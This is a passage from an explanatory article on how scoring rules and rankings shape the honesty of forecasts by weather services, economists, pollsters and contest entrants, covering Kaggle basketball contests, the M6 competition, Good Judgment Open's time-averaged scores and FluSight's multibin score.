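| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | Warm | −3.0 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| | Cool | −1.7 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | Warm | −6.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| | Cool | −3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The Weather Channel's forecasts were wetter than the government's, but the government's were themselves too dry. Silver calls the National Weather Service's forecasts "admirably well calibrated", whereas Bickel and colleagues found that most of its probabilities were not well calibrated by their statistical test. But its 20% and 30% forecasts for the next day, the range where The Weather Channel had been worst, were very close to well calibrated, so Silver was nearly right about those.

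Part of the dry bias may come from how the government's website displayed its forecasts. It never showed a 0% chance of rain and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%. If 30% of the forecasts were really 10% but appeared as blanks, that alone would account for an error of three percentage points. It is less likely to account for all of a six-point error, because 60% of the forecasts would have to be such blanks.

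CustomWeather's forecasts were too dry at every lead time, so being a commercial forecaster isn't enough to cause a wet bias. Its customers were businesses in fields such as energy and travel, which may care about forecasts of rain that never falls as well as missed rain. The Weather Channel's bias had shrunk or reversed by 2008–10 in most of the comparisons above, which is hard to reconcile with a standing policy of forecasting too much rain. But the later study used different stations and years, and did not retest same-day forecasts, where the original bias was clearest.

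The National Weather Service was also more skilful. A skill score is the percentage by which forecasts improve on the Brier score of always forecasting the average frequency of rain. For next-day forecasts in the cool season, the National Weather Service scored 47% and The Weather Channel 42%. In the warm season, they scored 36% and 33%.

These scores are not exactly comparable, because the two organisations' forecasts covered different hours in much of the country. In the West, The Weather Channel's next-day forecast period began three hours later, so it had to forecast further ahead. The periods were the same in the Northeast, and the National Weather Service still scored better there. Bickel and colleagues concluded that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the government's forecasts.

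The comparison is good evidence about which forecasts to trust, but weaker evidence about the effect of the Brier score. The two organisations differed in their software, staff and customers as well as in how they judged their forecasters. A better test would be to pay some of The Weather Channel's forecasters by Brier score and change nothing else. The National Weather Service also cannot represent forecasters who care only about their score, because many of its forecasters said they thought about the public.

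### What government forecasters said

About half of the 689 forecasters who answered Murphy and Winkler's 1972 survey said that their impressions of the public affected them, though not all in the same direction. Another 326 questionnaires did not come back, so the share among all the forecasters surveyed could be anywhere from about a third, which is still substantial, if none of the missing forecasters were affected, to about two-thirds if all of them were. The true range is probably narrower, because Murphy and Winkler believed that some offices had received more questionnaires than they had forecasters.

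We can't tell from the share of forecasters affected how far they moved their forecasts, or how often. Good calibration wouldn't prove they were honest either. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60% but reports 70% to sound decisive, while another believes it is 80% but reports 70% to sound cautious. If they make equal numbers of these forecasts and it rains as often as each believes, it will rain after 70% of them overall, and their office will look perfectly calibrated at 70% even though neither forecaster reported what they believed.

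Murphy and Winkler recommended that forecasters first work out more of their forecasts as probabilities, and translate them into yes-or-no statements for the public only if necessary. An office that kept the original probabilities would have something close to a record of its forecasters' judgments. Murphy and Winkler also recommended a brochure explaining the probabilities to the public, and more training for the forecasters, who showed some confusion about them too.

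### Economists and the consensus

Forecasters in other fields have reputations to protect too. An economist who predicts next year's growth usually knows what other economists have predicted. Employers and journalists may judge the economist against the average of those forecasts, called the consensus.

Suppose an economist expects growth of 3% and the consensus is 2%. If the only penalty is the squared error, the best report is 3%. Now suppose the employer also dislikes forecasts that stand out, and adds a penalty of *w* times the squared distance from the consensus. If *m* is the economist's own estimate and *c* is the consensus, the best report is

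*c* + (*m* − *c*)/(1 + *w*)

With *w* = 1, the economist reports 2.5%, halfway to the consensus. If standing out brings a reward, *w* is negative. With *w* = −0.2, the best report is 3.25%, further from the consensus than the economist's own estimate. The desire for a good reputation can push a forecast toward the consensus or away from it, depending on how the audience judges disagreement.

One reason to penalise disagreement is that good forecasters tend to agree with one another. Suppose half of all economists are skilled, and skilled ones agree with the consensus 80% of the time while the others agree 50% of the time. A client should then raise the probability that an economist is skilled from 50% to about 62% if the economist agrees with the consensus, and lower it to about 29% if the economist disagrees. An economist with a good reason to disagree may therefore keep quiet, especially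 if the client will decide whether to renew the contract before the outcome is known.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. Suppose 20 economists must each predict whether there will be a recession, and all of them believe the chance is 20%. After the outcome, newspapers divide their attention equally among those who were right. If 19 of them predict no recession, the last one can expect 0.8/20, or 4%, of the attention by agreeing with them, and 20% by being the only one to predict a recession.

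More economists will then switch until none can gain by switching. This happens when four predict a recession and 16 don't, because each can expect 5% of the attention. The four think a recession is unlikely, and they have the same information and incentives as the other 16. A reader would think the economists disagreed about the economy, when in fact they agree completely. Prizes for the most accurate forecaster can have a similar effect (see "Contests that reward the top places").

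An economist with little reputation to lose has more reason to take this gamble than one whose clients base costly decisions on every forecast, because those clients will notice the four years in five when the recession doesn't come.

These calculations show only that the incentives could exist. Economists may publish unusual forecasts because they use different models or information, and may stay near the consensus because they have sensibly learned from it. Comparing the forecasts economists publish under their names with those they give anonymously would provide stronger evidence. If the named forecasts were more extreme, that would suggest publicity-seeking, and if they were closer to the consensus, caution about reputation.

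### Pollsters who stay near the average

Election pollsters are herding when they adjust their results towards other polls or decline to publish results that stand out. Herding may protect a pollster's business and reputation, because being wrong alone can attract more attention than being wrong along with everyone else.

Herding should be detectable, because honest polls differ by chance. Suppose two candidates are tied and each pollster interviews a random sample of 800 voters. The difference between the candidates' shares will have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so only about 52% of polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less. It is very unlikely that 80 out of 100 polls would do so by chance.

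But the number of close polls could have an innocent explanation. Pollsters often adjust their samples to match the electorate, sometimes by asking people how they voted last time. Suppose the previous election was also a tie, and 95% of each party's voters are staying with it. If pollsters give each party's past voters half of the total weight, the standard error of the lead falls to about 1.5 points, and about 90% of polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less. The 80 close polls would then be fewer than expected, even if no pollster had looked at anyone else's result.

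This calculation assumes that people remember and report their past votes correctly. If they don't, the adjustment can move all the polls in the same wrong direction while still making them agree. A narrow spread is therefore neither proof of herding nor a sign that the polls are accurate. An investigator would need to know each pollster's method and whether the pollster chose it before seeing the results.

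A pollster may also move towards the average to be more accurate. Suppose nine other good polls of the same size are available. The average of all ten has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the pollster's own poll. A pollster judged by how close the published figure is to the election result would do best to publish the average. That figure would also be the pollster's honest judgment of the race, so publishing it would not be hedging.

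A figure that combines a new poll with the nine before it would mislead readers who took it for the new poll's result alone. Anyone averaging the published figures would count the first nine polls twice, and if every pollster did the same, later polls would add much less new information than they seemed to. A pollster can avoid this by publishing the poll's own result, however odd it looks, and giving a separate forecast of the election. Choosing the weighting method in advance and committing to publish every completed poll would make it harder to adjust or withhold an embarrassing result.

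## Contests that reward the top places

Newspapers can unintentionally create a contest among economists by giving the most attention to whoever was right when the others were wrong. Organisers of forecasting contests often create a similar incentive deliberately, by scoring every entrant with a proper rule but rewarding only those at the top of the ranking. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events that gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for them to travel to a conference. The report with the best expected score may not give an entrant the best chance of winning such a reward.

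### Ten forecasters and one prize

Suppose ten people enter a contest with one question and one prize, which goes to the best Brier score, with ties broken by a random draw. All ten believe that the event has a 60% chance of happening, and nine of them report 60%. If the tenth does the same, everyone ties and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth reports 61% instead, they win outright whenever the event happens, so their chance rises to 60%. This lie worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Reporting 100% would worsen it by 0.16 but win equally often, so someone who cares only about the prize has no reason to prefer the smaller lie.

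The other nine can work this out too. The contest can then settle with six people reporting 100% and four reporting 0%, a false disagreement like the one among the economists. Each person has a 10% chance of the prize, and anyone who switched sides or moved to the middle would have a smaller chance.

The average of their reports is still 60%, so an organiser who wanted only the average would lose nothing. But the results wouldn't show who the best forecaster was, only which people had guessed the right side.

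### Exaggerating to beat a rival

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who receive a proper score but also want to beat a rival. They showed that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe.

A simplified case shows how the two motives combine. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* earns 1 minus the Brier score, plus a bonus *B* for beating one rival. The rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, whatever the outcome. The forecaster therefore beats the rival with probability *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. The overall chance of the bonus is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which is a straight line in *r*, like the expected linear score, and so is highest at one of the extremes.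 The Brier score pulls the report back towards the belief, and the best compromise is

*r* = *p* + *B*(*p* − 0.5)

A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 80% if the bonus is half a perfect score, and 100% if it is 1.5 times a perfect score.

If this forecaster's beliefs are well calibrated, events given 80% will happen only 70% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that competition can make good forecasters look overconfident in this way, and that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration can still get well-calibrated probabilities. In the simplified case, a client who knows the size of the bonus can turn 80% back into 70%. But when the bonus is 1.5, everyone who believes 70% or more reports 100%, and the client can't tell their beliefs apart.

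Exaggeration sometimes helps people who average the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely partly on the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Competition counters this by encouraging them to rely more on what only they know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average and can make good use of honest forecasts.

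### Whether more questions restore honesty

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found some conditions under which forecasters report approximately what they believe, but others under which they would misreport in equilibrium, even in a contest with many questions. Organisers often assume that gaming stops working in such contests because luck evens out, an assumption the researchers call folklore.

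The assumption can fail if the ten forecasters agree on every question. Even with 1,000 questions, one of them could change a single forecast from 60% to 61% and win the prize 60% of the time. More questions help when the entrants' forecasts differ, because their total scores then spread out and a small change to one forecast rarely decides the winner.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much an entrant could gain. In them, a perfect predictor, who knows the exact probability distribution each answer is drawn from, competed against 30 less accurate rivals. The questions asked for a quantity rather than a yes or no, and the simulations used the scoring rule that Metaculus, a forecasting website, had at the time. The table shows how often the perfect predictor finished in the top three of a five-question contest.

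| Strategy | Chance of a top-three finish |
|---|---|
| Honest on all five questions | 13.46% |
| Best distortion found for one question | 16.2% |
| Best distortion found for two questions | 17.3% |

If the top three of the 31 entrants were picked at random, each entrant would have a 9.7% chance of being among them. Perfect knowledge added only about four percentage points to that chance, and distorting the forecasts on two questions added about four more. Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 simulations of each strategy, which is enough to make the gain from distorting one forecast convincing, but the further gain from distorting a second is small enough to be chance. They also picked the best results from the many distortions they tried, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

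The incentive to distort the forecast on any single question was much weaker in contests with about ten questions. But an entrant in a longer contest can distort more forecasts, so honesty may still not be the best policy at that length. In another simulation, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, the perfect predictor finished in the top five about 10% of the time. Some groups whose forecasts were slightly off-centre did so about 15% of the time. Their scores were worse on average but varied more, which helped them reach the top.

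Yes-or-no questions gave a similar result. In 10,000 simulated contests of ten questions each, some skilled entrants picked the question they thought closest to 50% and randomly forecast either 0% or 100%. If the true chance is 50%, a correct guess improves the average Brier score over ten questions by 0.025, and a wrong one worsens it by 0.075. These entrants reached the top five more often than any other group. Equally skilled entrants who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled entrants, whose large errors sometimes happened to improve their scores.

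### Basketball games set to certainty

The best-documented examples come from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions that runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournaments. Entrants give the probability that one team would beat the other for every possible pairing. For years the contest used the logarithmic score, averaged over the games played, and paid only the top few places. In 2016 the five prizes ranged from $1,000 to $10,000, and each entrant could submit two sets of predictions.

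Arfa and Femiano, who entered the 2015 contest, gave a talk afterwards with the advice "Gamble more" (*Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, 2015). They reported that most of the top teams and most of the bottom ones had manually adjusted their predictions for a few games, but gave no figures. The arithmetic supports their advice. They had finished 79th of 341 teams with a score of 0.480, and the winner had 0.439 (lower is better). The penalty on a game is 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a correct forecast of 100%, so each correct gamble on an even game improves the average over 63 games by 0.011. Four correct gambles would have put Arfa and Femiano ahead of the winner. A person guessing at random gets four even games right one time in 16.

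Another 2015 entrant, Juho Kokkala, took an entry that someone else had shared publicly and raised Kentucky's chance of winning to 100% in every game. The unaltered entry finished 42nd. According to *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016), a blog post about the contest, Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two if Kentucky had won all its games. A reader replied to the post, admitting that in a different contest they had picked Arizona to beat Kentucky in the final, even though their own prediction favoured Kentucky, because too many rivals would also pick Kentucky.

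*Double check your work (Kaggle Women's NCAA tournament 2019)* (2019) is an entrant's account of preparing two entries for the women's contest, one with plain predictions and one meant to treat first-game wins by Michigan, Michigan State and Buffalo as certain. The entrant thought there was about a 10% chance that all three would win. A coding error left the two entries identical. After Michigan and Buffalo had won, the entrant was 294th of 505 and calculated that the intended entry would have been 15th.

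These accounts are much stronger evidence than a set of suspicious forecasts. The 2019 entrant stated the motive, and the plain entry shows the judgment that the other entry was meant to depart from. But people who write about their gambles may not be typical, and the accounts can't show how many entrants gambled.

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won the 2017 contest, told Kaggle in an interview that he had built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that reproduces part of the interview, describes how he simulated 10,000 leaderboards. He estimated that submitting his models' average probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that his optimised submission raised this to 25%.

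Part of that gain may have come from entering twice, since the 25% was for two entries and the 15% appears to be for one. The estimate also depended on his model of the other entrants, which he had trained on the 2015 contest. More people did well in 2017 than the model predicted, though it was about right on the score needed for fifth place. His win therefore doesn't prove that the method worked, but a contest meant to produce accurate forecasts did lead a skilled statistician to spend time forecasting the other contestants. His employer, Battelle, reported in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* that he had beaten more than 440 competitors, and that he recognised the large role of luck and aimed to maximise it. For the next contest, which had only three prizes, he put his chance of winning one at about 4%.

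Differing from the other entrants matters more than making confident predictions. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, a 2016 entrant's blog post, describes a simulation of 900 competitors who all knew the true odds. In one version, competitors added different amounts of random noise to their predictions. Those who added the least had the best average rank, but none of the 88 most accurate won any money. Their predictions were so similar that someone with luckier errors always finished ahead of them. In another version, competitors pushed all their predictions towards 0% or 100% by different amounts, and the one who made no change won the most. Pushing the predictions made every favourite a gamble, and a few upsets were enough to ruin an entry.

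Being different also helps more when there are more rivals. In a bracket pool, entrants predict the winner of each game in a tournament. An expert quoted in Syracuse University's *How to Win Your March Madness Bracket With Analytics‑Driven Strategies* (2026) recommends picking all the favourites in a pool with five or ten opponents, but says the same bracket can't win a large pool because too many other people will have it.

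Honest entrants can still do well. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026) describes an entry that placed 21st of 3,485 in the 2026 contest, which used the Brier score, after the entrant decided not to adjust a model's predictions by hand. Such adjustments are mathematically guaranteed to worsen the score only on average, and only if the model's probabilities are right, not "every time" as the post claims. The guarantee also doesn't cover the chance of finishing first. The switch to the Brier score may even have made gambling more attractive, because a wrong prediction made with certainty now carries a penalty of at most one point on one game, whereas under the logarithmic score it could ruin the whole entry.

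### A portfolio chosen for its rank

Every four weeks from March 2022 to February 2023, teams in the M6 competition gave probabilities for how each of 100 shares and funds would perform relative to the others, and chose a portfolio from the same list. The organisers ranked the portfolios by return relative to risk and gave prizes to the top five over the year and the top three in each quarter. A combined contest, the duathlon, averaged each team's ranks in forecasting and investment.

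Filip Staněk, an economist in Prague, won the duathlon by finishing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. Staněk (2024) explains in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* that his forecasts were good at predicting which assets would be volatile but not which would do best, so he couldn't turn them into a portfolio with better than normal returns. Instead, he chose positions according to his current rank. When a good final rank looked unlikely, he made his portfolio less like those of his rivals, and when he was doing well, he made it more like theirs. His simulations suggested that this strategy substantially improved the chance of a top rank, although its expected returns were negative.

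A trailing team that holds the same assets as the leader will rise and fall with the leader and never catch up, so it has to hold something different, even if that is a worse investment. The leader can protect its lead by copying the nearest challenger. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.41 between competitors' returns, ignoring sign, compared with 0.87 for random portfolios that could only bet on prices rising. Teams could therefore make their returns more or less similar to their rivals'.

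In a second paper, *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), Staněk models this strategy using short positions, which gain when prices fall. The average team bet somewhat more on rises than on falls, so a team with more short positions would tend to do well when the others did badly. Prices usually rise over time, which probably explains why the strategy loses money on average. Staněk also tested whether the 163 teams that competed all year differed in skill, and found that their results were consistent with every team having the same expected performance. Some teams may still have been better than others, because one year is a short time to detect skill. But if luck decided most of the ranking, choosing which risks to take could matter more than investing well.

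This is another clear admission, though it concerns investments rather than reported probabilities. Staněk didn't give up a better portfolio, because he had tried to find one and failed. He reports that other teams' portfolios were consistent with his findings, but this is weaker evidence, because a team that takes more risk when it is behind may have changed its mind about the market.

Professional fund managers face similar incentives. Staněk cites a 1996 study by Brown and others, which looked at managers whose pay depended on relative performance. Those who were behind at mid-year tended to choose more volatile portfolios in the second half than those who were ahead.

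### Keeping the reasoning private

An entrant who reports every probability honestly can still make the contest less useful by hiding the evidence behind their forecasts. Forecasters paid for their own scores lose nothing when others learn from their reasoning, but forecasters ranked against each other can lose places if their reasoning improves a rival's forecast.

Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." They also counted how often the top ten commented. One commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, the other nine on 21% or fewer, and the median was 9%. These rates don't show how much the ranking discouraged commenting, since writing comments takes time and some forecasters would have stayed quiet anyway. The quotation is better evidence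 because it gives the reason, though it comes from one person.

In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers responded by requiring at least three comments from each participant after the first round. But entrants can meet a quota without revealing their best ideas. On some platforms, they also reveal information just by making a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen note that if a forecaster with a good record forecasts 100% without commenting, others may guess that the forecaster knows something.

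Competition can also reward false information. In July 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on PredictIt, a betting market. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at the lower price. The group denied that it had meant to move the market. Sempere and Lawsen thought misleading information was not yet an urgent problem on forecasting platforms but might become one if prizes grew.

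One proposal is to score a group of forecasters together, so that each member gains when the others improve. Lichtendahl and Winkler also aim to make competitors cooperate, using joint scoring rules under which forecasters share business. Such rules would suit a team of analysts better than a public contest, because an organiser who wants to hire or reward one person still needs to compare individuals.

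### Awarding the prize by lottery

Organisers could restore the guarantee of a proper score by paying every entrant according to their own score. But a single large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues therefore looked for a way to award one prize without giving anyone a reason to misreport. They proved that such a contest must involve chance. Without chance, a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while an entrant has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one.

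A raffle that gives entrants tickets in proportion to their scores is still improper, because it rewards them for overstating the chance of an unlikely outcome. On a single question, an outcome that surprises everyone leaves fewer tickets in the draw, so each ticket is worth more. If two entrants both believe that an event has a 90% chance and one reports this honestly, the other has the best chance of winning by reporting about 80%. Against a large field of honest rivals, the best report is about 63%.

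The method that Witkowski and colleagues propose, called ELF, avoids this by keeping the total fixed. It borrows an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who set each forecaster's payment by comparing their score with the average of the others. With *n* entrants and scores of 1 minus the Brier score, each entrant's chance of the prize is

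(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 100%. The entrant can't influence the others' average, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. In the contest with ten forecasters who all believe 60%, the tenth has a 10% chance of winning by reporting 60%, but only an 8.4% chance by reporting 100%. In theory, the entrant's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because there is only one prize.

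The drawback is that winning the prize is weak evidence of who forecast best. With *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance. A forecaster whose Brier score is 0.05 better than everyone else's has a 1.05% chance, compared with 1% for an average entrant. Such a small gain gives entrants little reason to work hard. ELF also can't use the logarithmic score, because its unlimited penalties could make an entrant's chance negative. Each entrant starts with an equal share, so someone who enters ten times under false names gets about ten times the chance of winning, and the organiser would have to check identities.

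For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose I-ELF, which runs a separate lottery on each question and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but it can do so very slowly. In a contest between two forecasters, one whose Brier score is 0.05 better than the other's wins each lottery 52.5% of the time and needs about 1,100 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. Comparing total scores would take only about 100 questions if the gap between their scores typically varied by 0.3 from question to question. With 100 entrants and the same advantage, I-ELF would need more than 200,000 questions to give the best forecaster a 95% chance of finishing ahead of any particular rival.

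I-ELF also assumes that learning about one question wouldn't change an entrant's beliefs about the others. Questions about several states in the same election break this assumption. Winning one more lottery matters only when the entrants' totals are close. If close totals are more likely when one party does well everywhere, an entrant does best to report the probabilities that would hold in that case. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies a weaker standard for such contests, which requires every report worth considering to be within a set distance of the entrant's belief. ELF works with related questions, but adding more of them doesn't raise its limit of 2/*n*.

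Sempere and Lawsen recommend lotteries for contests with few questions, but warn that lotteries won't work if entrants care more about being known as the best than about the money. The organiser could keep the winners anonymous, though the prize might then have to be larger to attract entrants. The problem is harder to fix with a title such as "superforecaster", which is valuable because it implies that the holder earned it by skill. Good Judgment Open, the project's public website, also used an improper time-weighted score (see "Improper scores built from proper parts"). Developers of AI models compete for a similar reputation on public leaderboards (see "What models do under the same kinds of score").

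## Improper scores built from proper parts

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open can revise their forecasts every day until a question closes, so the site has to combine many daily Brier scores into one. Organisers also have to combine scores from different questions, and they sometimes alter a score to make it easier to interpret. A proper score can become improper at any of these steps.

### Questions that can end early

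In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question had been open. If the event happened early, the site closed the question and averaged over the days so far instead of the days planned. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this made the score improper.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. Otherwise it won't happen at all, and the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened by then, 0% for the other 50. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole question, and the score is (1 − *r*)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and the score is (2/52)*r*². The expected score is therefore

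0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

The expected score is lowest when *r* is about 74%, where it is 0.026. The honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081.

The early reports count 26 times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. Like the payment that was worth twice as much on a rainy day, this multiplies the odds that the forecaster should report, turning 1 to 9 into 26 to 9, or 74%. The multiplier can be much larger. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance that an event will happen on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that. The multiplier is then 730, and the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen put it at 99.86%, but their own formula gives 88%.)

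This incentive exists whenever a question can end early in only one way, such as whether a leader will leave office or whether two countries will sign a deal. Dividing by the question's planned length removes the incentive, because each day's forecast then has the same weight whatever happens. Metaculus already did this in 2021. Under this rule, questions that ended early earned few points, which surprised new users so often that the site added an explanation to its FAQ.

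Sempere and Lawsen found one question on which the forecasts fitted the incentive. It asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's early probabilities were too high, and the later decline looked very different from what they would expect if forecasters were only adjusting for the time left. But large protests were demanding Prayut's resignation in late 2020, so forecasters may have honestly thought he was most likely to lose office in the first few weeks. One question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

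Sempere and Lawsen did not think the forecasters had consciously exaggerated. They suggested that forecasters may learn from a flawed score as if it were feedback on their accuracy, or that those who happen to exaggerate may end up ranked highest.

More direct evidence comes from CSET-Foretell, which used the same software. One question asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the platform's top 1% commented that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" could only come years later, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". This forecaster was giving extra weight to the outcome that would come sooner, which would distort reports even under a proper score. We can't tell from the comment what the forecaster believed, only that they had a motive to misreport it.

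Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the matter during a US intelligence research agency's tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The private platform where superforecasters work uses a proper score. Giving the same superforecasters the same questions on both platforms would be a good test of whether the flawed score changed their forecasts.

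The flaw also casts some doubt on a well-known finding from that tournament. The Good Judgment Project improved its scores by *extremizing*, or pushing the crowd's combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question, and can't happen later. Under the flawed score, raising the early forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150. An ordinary Brier score for the early forecast would worsen from 0.240 to 0.263.

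There are good reasons to extremize, since people who independently arrive at 70% may each have different evidence. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the flaw had only a small effect on the finding. Their examples suggest an unfair advantage of 10% to 20%, whereas the project reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

### Choosing easy questions

Forecasting platforms usually let people choose which questions to answer. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) on a question with probability *q*. If their average is 0.09, they can therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

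Questions nearer 50% are certain to hurt the forecaster's score, because any forecast between 30% and 70% scores worse than 0.3² = 0.09 even if the more favourable outcome occurs.

The platform may therefore get honest forecasts, but few on the questions where the outcome is most uncertain. Some selection is useful. Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, advised forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work was likely to improve their forecasts. But the average Brier score rewards people for picking easy questions, whether or not their work helps.

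Many platforms deal with this by subtracting the crowd's score on a question from the forecaster's. Forecasters then have no reason to avoid a difficult question if they can beat the crowd on it. But if the platform averages these relative scores, forecasters still have a reason to skip questions on which the crowd is nearly right.

Sempere gave the example of a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd said 3% and the true chance was almost zero, correcting the forecast would improve on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0009. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering would lower their average margin, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal to people living below a dam.

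### Copying the crowd

A platform can solve that problem by adding up relative scores instead of averaging them, because even a small improvement on the crowd then increases the total. But this can reward people for copying the crowd on every question.

Suppose two forecasters report 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the first two have Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the copier scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the first two average 0.40 and the copier scores 0.36. The copier beats their average score by 0.04 either way. In general, reporting a crowd's average forecast beats the average of its members' scores by the variance of their forecasts. The copier is therefore guaranteed a gain on any question where people disagree, even without knowing anything about the subject.

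A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, replied to Sempere that copying the crowd's forecast gained nothing under the company's usual relative score. This is right if the platform compares each forecaster's score with the score of the crowd's combined forecast. Copying helps only if the platform uses the average of the members' scores instead. Two formulas that both seem to measure performance "relative to the crowd" can therefore create different incentives.

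Metaculus had a similar problem in 2021, because forecasters there usually lost points only if they were both wrong and confident. In Lawsen and Sempere's paper, one of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimates that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all of the site's scores are based on the logarithmic score, which is proper. Starting from a proper score is good, but the Good Judgment Open example shows that a platform also has to check how it combines the scores.

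Copying can be honest. Someone who knows nothing about a question should probably believe the crowd, and newcomers who make small adjustments to the crowd's forecast may improve it. The main harm is that copied forecasts make the crowd slower to respond to news. Suppose ten informed people report 30% and 40 others copy them. If news then leads the ten to report 80% and the copiers don't return to the site, the average rises only to 40%.

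Copying would also be a strong strategy on ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems and people. On some of its questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026 had scored worse than the prices they were given. None had beaten the prices by a convincing margin after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A high rank on such questions may therefore show only that a forecaster stayed close to the price.

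Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to make the crowd's forecasts worse. Someone could open several accounts, use them to make terrible forecasts, and look better by comparison. Sempere and Lawsen mention this possibility but give no example of anyone doing it.

Platforms could prevent selective answering by requiring everyone to answer every question, or by scoring people who skip a question as if they had given the crowd's forecast. The second method also removes the reward for copying the crowd by hand, though it gives less credit to people who forecast before there is much of a crowd. For important questions with small probabilities, such as the one about the dam, organisers could announce in advance that the relative score will count several times over. A proper score would stay proper, because the weight would be the same whether or not the dam failed.

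### The influenza contests

Since the 2013–14 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run FluSight, a flu forecasting contest. Teams gave probabilities for quantities such as the season's peak week and the share of doctor's visits that would involve flu-like symptoms. Until the 2018–19 season, the contest used a *multibin* logarithmic score, which gave credit for near misses. For the peak week, the score was the logarithm of the total probability a team had given to the correct week and the weeks on either side. For the share of visits, the total included the probability given to values within half a percentage point of the correct one.

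The organisers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", since a forecast that is off by one week may be as useful as a perfect one. The score was also less sensitive to later corrections in the data. But *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2019) showed how the score rewarded teams for misreporting their beliefs.

The table gives one of Bracher's examples, in which a team thinks the season will most likely peak in week 4. The "credit" is the total probability the team reported for the actual peak week and its neighbours.

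| Week of the peak | Team's belief | Credit for honest report | Best report | Credit for best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

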